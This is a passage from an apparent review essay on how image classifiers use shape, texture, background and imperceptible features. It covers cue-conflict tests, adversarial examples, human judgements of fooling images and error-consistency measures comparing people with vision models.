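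Style transfer also spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the outline occupies one place. A network that adds up evidence from every position will therefore have more evidence for the texture. One of the original control experiments supports this objection, because the networks' texture bias was weaker when Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white. They considered these pictures harder to interpret, since cutting a texture to an outline doesn't cleanly separate texture from shape either.

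The icons people clicked on were themselves silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to match outlines. Geirhos and colleagues asked another ten people to ignore shape and answer by texture, but they still gave many shape answers. These people used the same icons, though, so the control can't show whether the icons influenced the answers.

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in these pictures. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.73 out of 1 for shape and 0.29 for texture. If people can't agree on which texture a picture shows, their failure to answer by texture is weak evidence that they ignore it.

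Kim and colleagues also scored convolutional networks against the full list of ImageNet labels, rather than only the 16 categories in the original test. On average, the networks' top answer matched the shape in 4 percent of the pictures and the texture in 21 percent. Three quarters of the answers matched neither, and the shape-bias formula leaves them out. The formula also gives the same score, 80 percent, to a network that matches 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures and to one that matches 80 percent and 20 percent.

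### Preference and reliance

Even with perfect pictures, a conflict test would measure which cue a classifier favors when cues disagree, not which cues are necessary for classifying ordinary images. For example, a toy classifier might give a label 3 points for matching texture and 2 points for matching outline. A dog's outline with elephant skin scores 3 for elephant and 2 for dog, so the classifier answers "elephant". If the texture is smoothed away in an ordinary photograph of the dog, "dog" still scores 2 and "elephant" scores 0, so the classifier answers "dog". Removing texture doesn't reduce this classifier's accuracy, even though it chooses texture in every conflict.

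A classifier can also depend on an object's outline, even if texture outweighs outline whenever the two conflict. A komondor's coat has the same corded texture as a mop, so texture adds 3 points to both labels' scores for either picture, and the outline decides between them. If the outline is scrambled, the classifier can do no better than chance at choosing between the two labels.

Preference, then, is a comparison between two cues in the same picture. Reliance is the accuracy a classifier loses without a cue, and it varies with the other cues available and with the labels they have to separate. Burgert and colleagues set out to measure reliance. They took 800 photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories, and altered them in four ways:

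- To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid.
- To suppress texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces while keeping strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people took part. Each saw only one version of any photograph and chose from a list of written category names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

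| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

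The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80 percent of its accuracy without most of the texture, but only 28 percent when shuffling broke up local shape. A network that recognised dogs mainly by their fur should have kept much more of its accuracy after shuffling, since every piece still contains fur. Newer training methods raised the same architecture's shuffling result to 62 percent, but they don't help every network, since EfficientNet kept only 24 percent. CLIP's result was within half a point of people's.

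Comparisons between columns are less reliable than comparisons between rows. By the researchers' measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling on the 6 by 6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape. The 80 and 28 percent are therefore not directly comparable, and a filter that removed more texture might have lowered the network's accuracy further. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet, which may affect a network more than a person. Some newer networks are trained on pictures with patches cut out or replaced, which may make shuffled pictures easier for them to classify. The comparison between people and the standard ResNet-50 on the same shuffled pictures is more reliable, and it shows a gap of nearly 50 points.

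Networks also rely on different cues for different kinds of images. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on medical images, removing colour usually reduced performance most. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture, which makes sense because fields and housing estates have no characteristic outline.

Kim and colleagues tried to fix how preference is measured instead. Their test has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as brain coral. Each picture contains only the relevant cue. The score for each cue is the average of $1/r$, where $r$ is the position of the correct label in the network's ranking of all its labels, so a correct label in second place scores 0.5 and one in hundredth place scores 0.01. Texture made up 49 percent of the standard ResNet-50's combined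 score, compared with 77 percent on the original conflict pictures.

The even split between shape and texture agrees with Burgert and colleagues, but it is partly to be expected, because the test's categories were selected so that each cue works well. Kim and colleagues also validated their test by checking that it ranked training methods as they had predicted, which is a weak check if the predictions are wrong. Their more useful finding may be that, among 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways, the more accurate ones tended to score higher on both shape and texture. Asking which of the two a network "really" uses had obscured this pattern.

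### The same pieces in two arrangements

Shuffling the pieces of a photograph destroys its overall shape without creating another. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) made the same pieces form two different objects. They used an image generator that starts from noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a text description. To make pieces that look like a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another, for example, the generator made two predictions at each step. The first was for the current picture, described as a wolf, and the second was for the picture with its 16 square pieces rearranged, described as an elephant. The program then put the second prediction back into the original order and added it to the first.

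A classifier gets credit only if it labels both arrangements correctly. There are nine categories, so guessing would succeed about once in 81 attempts. Any cue within a single piece is the same in both pictures, so it can't distinguish them. BagNets scored near chance, which suggests that cues at the joins between pieces aren't enough to identify the categories.

The 86 models Doshi and colleagues tested ranged from almost no success to nearly the human level. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels got 23.6 percent of the anagram pairs right. A SigLIP model of the same type, with almost the same ImageNet accuracy (75.0 percent against 76.4), got 77.8 percent. Training on repainted photographs and adversarial training both raised the old shape-bias score a great deal but hardly changed the anagram score. These methods seem to have made networks use texture less without making them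 better at recognising a whole shape. Across all the models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41 percent of the variation in the other.

The researchers also tested how DINOv2, a transformer that scored 61.1 percent, combines information across an image by restricting one layer at a time. When each patch of the image could draw only on patches one or two steps away in a middle layer, the score collapsed. When each patch could draw only on more distant patches, the score changed little. DINOv2 therefore needs long-range comparisons to tell the wolf from the elephant.

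Some of the weaker transformer's failures may come from the unfamiliar style of the pictures, which are imitation paintings in black on grey. That model learned from ImageNet photographs, while SigLIP learned from a vast range of web images with captions. Still, the high scores are hard to explain without sensitivity to whole shapes, and they show that a claim about "image classifiers" based on ResNet-50 does not apply to every newer model.

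### Sheep in empty fields

In all these experiments the object fills much of the picture. Ordinary photographs also show a setting, which for some labels is an excellent clue. Janelle Shane, the optics researcher who reported the sheepless landscape in Nautilus in 2018, found that Microsoft's service tagged every green, treeless landscape of that kind as containing sheep.

Shane then looked at sheep in unusual places. The software she tried labelled sheep indoors as cats, and it labelled sheep on leashes, and sheep or goats in someone's arms, as dogs. It sometimes labelled sheep in water as birds or polar bears, and it labelled goats in trees as birds or possibly giraffes. It labelled orange-dyed sheep as flowers. Shane attributes these errors to the training photographs, because many of those labelled "sheep" showed grassy hillsides and the labels didn't indicate which part of the picture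 was the sheep.

The pictures of empty fields are the stronger evidence because they contained no animal. In the other pictures, more than the background changed. A sheep in someone's arms is partly hidden and in an odd position, and a dyed sheep has lost its usual colour. Shane also collected striking failures, many of them through a Twitter thread, so her examples can't show how often such errors happen. A controlled test would paste the same cut-out sheep onto a field, a kitchen floor and a lake. Any change in the label would then have to come from the setting or from the pasting itself.

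### How few pixels keep a confident label

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, located the parts of a picture that a classifier uses without deciding in advance what counted as object or background. Their program replaces pixels with an average value, at each step choosing the pixel whose loss lowers the classifier's confidence least. They use the term "sufficient input subset" for the last few pixels left that together keep the confidence above a threshold. For large pictures, a faster version uses the gradient to replace many pixels at a time.

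Inception v3's confidence on ImageNet photographs stayed at or above 90 percent when an average of only 9.1 percent of the pixels were kept. Many of these pixels were not on the object. For a pizza, they lay mostly along the edge of the plate and on the table; for a giant panda, they included bamboo; and for a traffic light, they were in the sky. Across 1,000 photographs, the kept pixels were concentrated near the borders.

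Carter and colleagues take the borders as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds, but their search method may have exaggerated the effect. When they ran the faster program on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, it again favoured the edges of the picture, while the slower program found different subsets for the same kind of network. A picture can also contain several groups of pixels that are each enough for a confident label. Finding one in the bamboo shows that the bamboo is enough, but not that the network would fail without it or that it made no use of the panda when the panda was visible.

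The CIFAR-10 results are more extreme: on average, less than 5 percent of the pixels, about 50 out of 1,024, were enough for 99 percent confidence. When the researchers kept only a selected 5 percent of each test picture, their three networks were right 92 to 95 percent of the time, about the same as for whole pictures. With a random 5 percent, the networks did no better than guessing. Four people who looked at selected pixels from 100 of the pictures got 19.2 percent right, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a classifier is highly confident in a label based on pixels that people find meaningless.

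Every visible pixel in these sparse pictures comes unchanged from a real photograph of the right class, unlike in the fooling images of 2014. The pictures are still artificial, since real photographs don't look like 50 coloured dots on a blank field.

Pixel subsets chosen for one network usually didn't work on another. One ResNet-18 labelled 94.8 percent of its own subsets correctly, but a second ResNet-18, trained the same way from different starting weights, labelled only 25.8 percent of them correctly. Yet new networks trained only on the selected 5 percent of pixels reached roughly full accuracy on test pictures reduced in the same way. Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels form genuine statistical patterns in the data.

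The near-perfect accuracy may overstate how much information the dots contain about ships and frogs, because a trained network guided the choice of pixels in both the training and test pictures. If the program tends to keep pixels in one arrangement for pictures that this network classifies as "ship" and in another for "frog", a new network can learn to infer the first network's classifications from the arrangement.

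The size of the subsets seems to matter in practice. Networks needed fewer pixels to be confident about pictures they got wrong than about pictures they got right. Hiding a random fifth of the pixels during both training and testing made networks need larger subsets. It also lowered their accuracy by one to three points on clean pictures and raised it by five or six on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged ones. An adversarially trained network also gave confident answers to nonsensical subsets.

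### Learning from labels that look wrong

If networks can learn from patterns that people don't see, adversarial perturbations may be less mysterious than they look. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of these perturbations alter a pattern that really does help to predict the label. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, written $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

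$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an opponent has made the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Suppose dog photographs contain a faint striped pattern one brightness level strong, and cat photographs contain the same pattern with light and dark reversed. The pattern is useful to a classifier because it predicts the label perfectly. But it is not robust, because adding reversed stripes two levels strong turns the dog pattern into the cat pattern without anyone noticing. A dog's ears are also useful, and they are robust because no invisible change can remove them from a photograph. Ordinary training rewards whatever predicts the label, so it does not distinguish the stripes from the ears.

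To test whether real photographs contain such features, the researchers built a training set in which nearly every label would look wrong to a person. They took a photograph of, say, a dog, added a small perturbation that made a standard network classify it as a cat, and labeled it "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

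In one version, the program chose each new label at random, so an image's visible content did not predict its label. In another, it used a fixed rule, labeling all dogs as cats, all cats as some other class, and so on. The second version is harsher because a network that learned from what people see would call dogs "cats" and be wrong about almost every normal photograph.

| Training pictures | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, a simplified ImageNet |
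|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, with new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10 percent, so the new networks had learned something about real dogs and cats from pictures in which the only reliable clue was a perturbation too small to notice. Ilyas and colleagues also trained five kinds of network on a set of such pictures. The kinds that learned most from it were also the most easily fooled by adversarial pictures computed on the original network. This fits their explanation that some perturbations work on several networks because those networks have learned the same fragile features.

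Another experiment removed fragile features from the training data. It started with unrelated photographs and altered each one until its embedding in an adversarially trained network matched that of a training image. A network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way had considerable resistance to adversarial attack, so changing the data provided some of the protection that usually requires adversarial training.

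In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of the replies that soon followed, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations also contained faint traces of robust features, such as a hint of the cat in the altered dog. He estimated that these traces could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88 percent accuracy on the pictures with random labels. They are a poor explanation for the 43.7 percent accuracy on the version with a fixed rule, where the robust features that people can see point strongly to the wrong answer, so the lower figure is more convincing.

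*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) argues that the claim does not hold for all adversarial examples. Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but don't carry over to others. A new network trained on pictures altered in this way did not learn to classify normal photographs. These perturbations exploit a fault in one network's weights and contain no pattern that belongs to dogs or cats. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist, but claim that useful fragile features are enough to keep networks vulnerable, whatever other causes there may be. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), they also credit the replies with helping to make some of these features visible.

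Later work has kept both categories. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that use fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which it attributes to blind spots in one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies a stricter standard of usefulness. If fragile features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone, not just do well on one labelling task.

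The philosopher Cameron Buckner asks whether these features are artefacts of how a network processes images or useful knowledge about the world that people happen to lack. People's inability to see a feature doesn't show which it is. Ilyas and colleagues make a related point when they describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon, because people decide which changes to an image ought not to count.

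The test photographs in these experiments come from the same collections as the training photographs, so high test accuracy doesn't show whether a feature that predicts "dog" belongs to dogs or to the way somebody gathered and compressed the pictures. Carter and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that based its decisions on rulers, which dermatologists had put beside lesions they already suspected. The rulers did predict cancer in that collection, but they would be useless for a patient whom no doctor had examined. A subtle pattern in the skin that kept predicting cancer across clinics and cameras would be useful even if no dermatologist could see it. Distinguishing such a pattern from an artifact like the ruler requires pictures from a different source, and preferably an explanation of what produces the pattern.

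## Comparing human and machine judgements

People who overlook a pattern may still see it once someone tells them what to look for. Nguyen and colleagues described some of the images they evolved to fool AlexNet as totally unrecognisable to human eyes. Zhou and Firestone (2019) noted in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that hardly anyone had tested such claims on people. They told volunteers that a machine had labelled some odd pictures and asked them to guess which label it had given each one.

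### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone recruited 200 people online for most of their experiments and 400 for the last, and excluded anyone who quit early or clicked through too fast. In the first experiment, people saw 48 of the patterned fooling images one at a time. They chose between two labels for each, AlexNet's own and one taken at random from the other 47 images. People picked AlexNet's label 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. They preferred it for 45 of the 48 images, and 98 percent of participants did better than chance.

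Random alternatives make this fairly easy, because a round golden blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel. In the second experiment, the alternative was therefore AlexNet's own second choice, which for the golden blob was "pretzel". In the third experiment, people chose from all 48 labels. One group tried to guess the machine's answer, and another answered the question "What is this?" The two groups did about equally well, so the instruction to think like a machine made little difference.

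The remaining experiments used coloured static, handwritten digits with a few altered pixels, photographs with a small patch of visible noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with altered surfaces, such as an orange that a network labels "power drill". In every experiment, more than 80 percent of participants scored above chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people can reliably predict by intuition how machines will classify images, even images designed to fool the machines.

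Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the same data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and calculated how often the average participant agreed with the machine.

| Images and choices | People above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, random alternative | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, machine's second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
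| Patterns, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static, eight images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine choices | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with altered surfaces | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Both columns of figures are correct, although the first suggests that nearly everyone can read these images and the second suggests that people usually can't. In the test with 48 images and 48 labels, someone guessing would match AlexNet once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches, plus half of the people with exactly one, so someone with two matches counted as much as someone with 48 would have.

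Dujmović and colleagues worked out what this count would give for blindfolded participants. The probability of $k$ matches by guessing is

$$P(k) = \binom{48}{k}\left(\frac{1}{48}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{47}{48}\right)^{48-k}$$

If people guessed at random, about 37 percent would get exactly one match and about 26 percent would get two or more. Half of the first group plus all of the second comes to 45 percent, so nearly half of the guessers would count as "above chance". The real participants clearly did better, at 88 percent, but a small effect is enough to produce a high count. If everyone had just a 10 percent chance of matching AlexNet on each image, about 98 percent would count as above chance.

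The effect was small. On average, people matched AlexNet on about five of the 48 images, and none of the 335 participants in the two 48-label tests matched it on half of them. Counting the people who show an ability can establish whether it is widespread, but the average is a better measure of how far it goes. People can tell something about why AlexNet chose its labels, but usually not enough to pick the one it chose from a long list.

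Agreement also varied widely around the average from one image to another. One pattern labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chainlink fence, and most of the disagreement disappears for images like that. Others have a feature that fits the label but could also fit other labels, such as the repeated rectangles in a "computer keyboard". For about three quarters of the images, the label people chose most often was different from AlexNet's, which on average ranked ninth or tenth in popularity among the 48.

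### Choosing the wrong answers

If people were using a colour or a curve to rule out unlikely labels, they should agree with the machine much less often when the other labels share that feature. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the patterns. For one with a fluorescent orange curve, which the machine labelled "volcano", they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the three alternatives. With alternatives chosen this way, 100 people agreed with the machine 28.5 percent of the time, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Another 100 people saw the same patterns with random alternatives and agreed 49.8 percent of the time.

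The harder version is somewhat unfair to people. Nguyen and colleagues' program had bred each pattern to get a high score for its label, so the network was bound to prefer that label to "table lamp". The researchers also chose alternatives that they judged to resemble the pattern. People's results with random labels probably overstate how well they understand the machine's choice, and their results with these similar-looking alternatives may understate it. Still, most people could not use what they saw to distinguish "volcano" from three other labels, although the network's features distinguish it from 999.

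Agreement between people and the machine also depended on which pattern represented a label. Dujmović and colleagues had one group choose the most and least convincing of five patterns for each of ten labels. They then showed the convincing patterns to 100 people and the unconvincing ones to another 100, with random alternative labels in both cases. People who saw the convincing patterns agreed with the machine well above chance, while those who saw the unconvincing ones agreed with it below chance. The network was equally confident about both sets. This counts against the idea that the network represents some categories, such as penguin, much as people do and others in an alien way.

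How researchers generate the images also matters. Zhou and Firestone's participants had some success with static from the 2014 experiments, where close inspection sometimes reveals a small object near the centre. Dujmović and colleagues generated their own static with a standard method and asked people which of three images matched a label. Agreement was at chance overall and not significantly better for any single image. People were also at chance with static that a digit-recognising network had labelled.

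The researchers also tested whether people can read a pattern only if it reflects something that many networks have learned, rather than one network's quirks. They used 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. People again did well with random alternatives, but they fell slightly below chance with similar-looking ones. They were not answering at random, since they agreed with one another more than with the networks.

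### What a person knows and what a person answers

Few people would call a striped pattern a crossword puzzle if they could use their own words. Zhou and Firestone suggest that the gap between people and machines looks larger than it is because people can describe an image freely, while a classifier must choose from a fixed list of labels. A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, and people can say which they mean. A classifier must output "crossword puzzle" both for an actual crossword and for a pattern that resembles a crossword more than it resembles anything else on the list.

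Firestone (2020) developed this into a general argument in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. Babies, for example, drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats than at one resting on a surface. Their poor control of their hands hides some of what they know. Firestone argues that a comparison between two minds is fair only if it allows for such limits on performance.

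A classifier can only answer with labels from a fixed list. A person might describe the crossword image as grey and white bars on a swirling background, but AlexNet can't, even if its features would support that description. When people have to choose from the same short list, their answers move towards the machine's. The bizarre label alone is therefore weak evidence that the network sees the image in a completely different way from people.

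Comparisons can also mislead because people and networks receive different inputs. A network receives exact pixel values, but a person sees the image on a screen through eyes with limited sharpness. Some adversarial perturbations are too small to alter the colours that a screen displays. Firestone describes an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, who added a model of the human retina in front of several networks and looked for perturbations that still caused errors. A picture of a cat altered this way gained features that looked doglike to people too, and people who saw such pictures only briefly sometimes called the cat a dog. The effect was modest; according to Dujmović and colleagues, people's accuracy fell by less than 10 percent.

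A third kind of unfairness comes from choosing test images that suit only one side. In the experiments with cropped photographs, the crops were selected to suit people. Human accuracy dropped abruptly once a crop became slightly too small, whereas networks lost accuracy gradually. When *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* used crops selected for a network, the network's accuracy dropped abruptly too. People and the network still needed different parts of the picture, but the difference in how suddenly they failed was mostly due to the choice of crops.

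Fairer tests can also confirm a difference between people and machines. In Firestone's example, nine convolutional networks learned to judge whether two abstract shapes touched or one enclosed the other, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. The networks could handle the images and the way of answering, so an unfamiliar format is unlikely to explain the failure. The result dates from the 2010s and concerns networks that only pass information forward through their layers, so it shouldn't be extended to the vision-language models of 2026 without new tests.

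The argument about competence would be too convenient if researchers could blame every strange answer on an untested restriction. For the fooling images, Dujmović and colleagues tested one by giving people a fixed list of labels, as Firestone recommends. Agreement with the machine almost disappeared when the list contained good competitors. Restricted answers therefore explain why people never volunteer the machine's label, but not why they can't recognise it as the best of four.

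Zhou and Firestone suggest that limited eyesight explains why people and networks disagree about images with invisible perturbations, such as one that makes a network label a panda as a gibbon. Dujmović and colleagues doubt that it explains much of the overall difference between human and machine judgements. The same program produced some patterns that people matched to their labels and others that they did not, with no obvious difference in how visible the details were. Networks also make mistakes when an object's colour or pose changes, which people see clearly but treat as irrelevant to what the object is.

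### Image changes that shift people's own categories

These experiments all test whether people can make sense of a machine's strange answers. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, instead tested whether a machine could find small image changes that alter what people report seeing. They used ResNet-50 networks with and without adversarial training. For each photograph, a program used the network's gradient to find a change that would make the network stop choosing the correct category, or choose a particular wrong one.

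The size of a change is its pixel distance, with each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. For a 224 by 224 image, the largest possible distance is $\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 388. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. The researchers focused on changes of up to 30 because they had estimated that random noise of that size does not change people's answers.

The researchers showed each picture to people online for a fifth of a second, followed by a blank screen and buttons for nine kinds of animal, from dog to insect. In all, 119 people took part. The researchers adjusted the results for careless clicks, which they estimated by mixing in pictures of plain circles and triangles.

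Changes computed on the ordinary ResNet-50 hardly affected people. With changes of size 30 computed on an adversarially trained network, people chose a category other than the original about 90 percent of the time. When the changes targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal about 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent expected from guessing. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference, so brief viewing alone does not explain the effect.

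The researchers also blended each photograph with a randomly chosen picture of the target animal, up to the same limit of 30. For two photographs 130 apart, this covers about 23 percent of the distance between them. The blending had almost no effect on people's answers. The changes made using the robust network were evidently in directions that affect what people see far more, within the same limit.

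When the program started from internet and social media photographs instead of ImageNet animals, people chose the target animal 55 percent of the time. They did so 70 percent of the time when it started from random noise. The program could also target two animals at once, and it often combined features of both in one picture.

A distance of 30 is larger than the word "small" suggests. It is an average change of about 20 brightness levels out of 255 at every pixel, roughly ten times the difference that remained between the altered geese and their target terriers. Tramèr and colleagues replaced an entire goldfinch with a pineapple at a distance of only 19. A distance of 30 is therefore easily enough to draw parts of another animal, if the program changes the right pixels.

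This also affects what counts as a mistake. Gaziv and colleagues measure how often people abandon the original category, and they compare the changes to bugs in human vision. But if a program adds a cat's eyes and ears to a picture of a dog, a person who answers "cat" may be describing the new picture sensibly. A classifier that still answered "dog" could be the one that is wrong, because its answer would have stayed the same after the picture's meaning changed. The experiment shows that pictures from different human categories can lie closer together than people had assumed, whether or not either answer is an error.

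More importantly, only the adversarially trained ResNet-50 is a useful guide to which changes matter to people, even though the ordinary one has the same architecture. This fits the finding by Feather and colleagues that adversarial training makes metamers easier to recognise. Changes still had to be about twice as large to shift people's answers as often as a second robust network's. Training against larger perturbations didn't close the gap, and the most heavily trained network's changes disrupted people's answers less at a given size.

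Gaziv and colleagues don't claim that every photograph has such a neighbour for every category, or that robust networks find all the neighbours. They tested one family of networks and required people to choose one of nine animals. Someone who saw a jumble of fur with one clear ear might answer "cat" for the same reason that Zhou and Firestone's volunteers answered "bagel". Letting people answer in their own words would show how many saw a convincing cat.

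### Failing on the same images

Specially constructed images reveal little about whether people and networks make similar mistakes on pictures that nobody designed to fool them. Accuracy doesn't settle this either, because two observers who each get 90 percent of pictures right could fail on the same pictures or on completely different ones. Error consistency measures how far their failures coincide beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

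$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. In that case, two observers with 90 percent accuracy would both be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the pictures and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the expected agreement is 0.82. If they actually agree on 0.90 of the pictures, error consistency is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

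For 100 pictures, this means each observer fails on ten, and five of those failures are shared. If their errors were unrelated, they would share one failure on average. Error consistency would be 1 if they shared all ten. It would be about −0.11 if they shared none, even though they would still agree on 80 pictures.

Error consistency can't reach 1 when two observers have different accuracies. Suppose a person gets 90 of 100 pictures right and a network gets 50. Even if the network fails on all ten pictures that the person fails on, they agree on only 60. The agreement expected by chance is 0.5, so error consistency can be at most 0.2. A low value may therefore mean that a network is much less accurate than people, so researchers need to report both accuracies alongside it.

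The measure also does not depend on which wrong answer each observer gives. If one calls a komondor a mop and the other calls it a bear, they count as agreeing because both are wrong.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced error consistency in 2020 to compare people with convolutional networks. Geirhos and other colleagues published a larger comparison in 2021. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) note in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* that the gap between people and models persisted even in the best models of 2021. The images and human answers from the 2021 comparison became a standard test set called modelvshuman, which contains 16 object categories and 17 kinds of distortion, including blur, noise and reduced contrast.

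Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, saw a problem with averaging over all these distortions. A blur setting of 5 and a contrast setting of 5 percent have no common scale, and at the highest settings people can't recognise anything. They therefore rated each distortion by how much it lowered human accuracy. They first converted each accuracy $a$ to $\ln(a/(1-a))$, which spreads out values close to 1, and then computed

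$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}}$$

The first term is the average converted accuracy on distorted pictures, the second is the average on undistorted pictures, and $s_{ud}$ is the standard deviation for undistorted pictures. In their data, the undistorted average was 2.14 (about 89 percent correct) and the standard deviation was 0.28. If a distortion lowered everyone's accuracy to 70 percent, the converted accuracy would be about 0.85 and the score about −4.6.

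The scores fell into four groups. Xu and colleagues compared models with people on the middle two, which they call near and far out-of-distribution. People lose a moderate amount of accuracy in the near group and struggle in the far group. The researchers left out the most extreme distortions, where people performed at chance and their mistakes no longer agreed with one another.

The comparison covered 31 models and used a second measure alongside error consistency. This measure, misclassification agreement, is how often two observers choose the same label when both get a picture wrong, corrected for chance. Xu and colleagues averaged the two measures and divided the result by the same average for pairs of people. A ratio of 1 would mean that a model agrees with people as much as people agree with one another.

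Vision-language models did well on both moderate and severe distortions. Convolutional networks were closer to people than vision transformers were on moderate distortions, but on severe ones the transformers did better than the convolutional networks and as well as the vision-language models. The paper's introduction gives the opposite order for convolutional networks and transformers, but its abstract, statistical rankings and discussion all support the order given here.

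Transformers were often more accurate than convolutional networks on undistorted pictures, but their mistakes under moderate distortion were less like people's, so better accuracy doesn't necessarily make errors more humanlike. Xu and colleagues suggest that people and convolutional networks may use similar texture cues while those cues remain, or may reach the same answers from different cues that usually occur together. Severe distortions then destroy the fine detail that convolutional networks seem to depend on.

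The networks' low accuracy may account for part of the drop in the far group, though. Under heavy blur and noise, the convolutional networks' error consistency with people was close to zero. If people get half of such pictures right and a network gets 10 percent right, error consistency can't exceed 0.2, even if they find the same pictures hard. Dividing by the value for pairs of people doesn't remove this limit, because people are about as accurate as one another.

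The model families differ in training data as well as architecture. The convolutional networks and most of the transformers learned from the standard ImageNet set, while the vision-language models learned from pictures with text. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of architecture and training. The transformer group also includes EfficientNet, which is a convolutional network. The human data are limited too, with four participants for each setting of a distortion.

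People agreed with one another more than any model agreed with them, and one person's mistakes predicted another's better than a model's did. Under moderate distortion, people often made the same wrong choice, which suggests that the picture contained a misleading cue. The same cue misled some models. Under a severe loss of contrast, people agreed strongly about which pictures were hard but much less about what those pictures showed. A score based only on right and wrong answers would have missed this difference between the two conditions.

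### Which way the confusions run

Misclassification agreement doesn't measure the direction of a confusion. A network may label many cats as dogs but few dogs as cats. Human similarity judgements can also depend on direction, as when people rate an ellipse as more like a circle than a circle is like an ellipse. A table of classification mistakes can represent these asymmetries, but cosine similarity can't, because it gives the same number whichever image comes first.

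Caglar and colleagues built confusion tables from about 83,000 human answers and from the answers of many networks to the same distorted pictures in 16 categories. Let $C_{ij}$ be the share of pictures from category $i$ that an observer puts in category $j$. If people call 10 percent of cats "dog" and 4 percent of dogs "cat", the difference $|C_{ij} - C_{ji}|$ is 0.06. Breadth is the share of the 120 category pairs with any difference, and strength is the average difference among the pairs that have one.

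Ten pairs with differences of 0.03 each would give a breadth of 0.083 and a strength of 0.03. One pair with a difference of 0.30 would give a breadth of 0.008 and a strength of 0.30. The differences total 0.30 in both cases, but the observer has many slight leanings in the first and a single strong one in the second.

| | Breadth | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.712 | 0.042 |
| All networks together | 0.535 | 0.141 |
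| Networks trained on one distortion | 0.503 | 0.030 |
| Networks trained on mixed noise | 0.583 | 0.025 |

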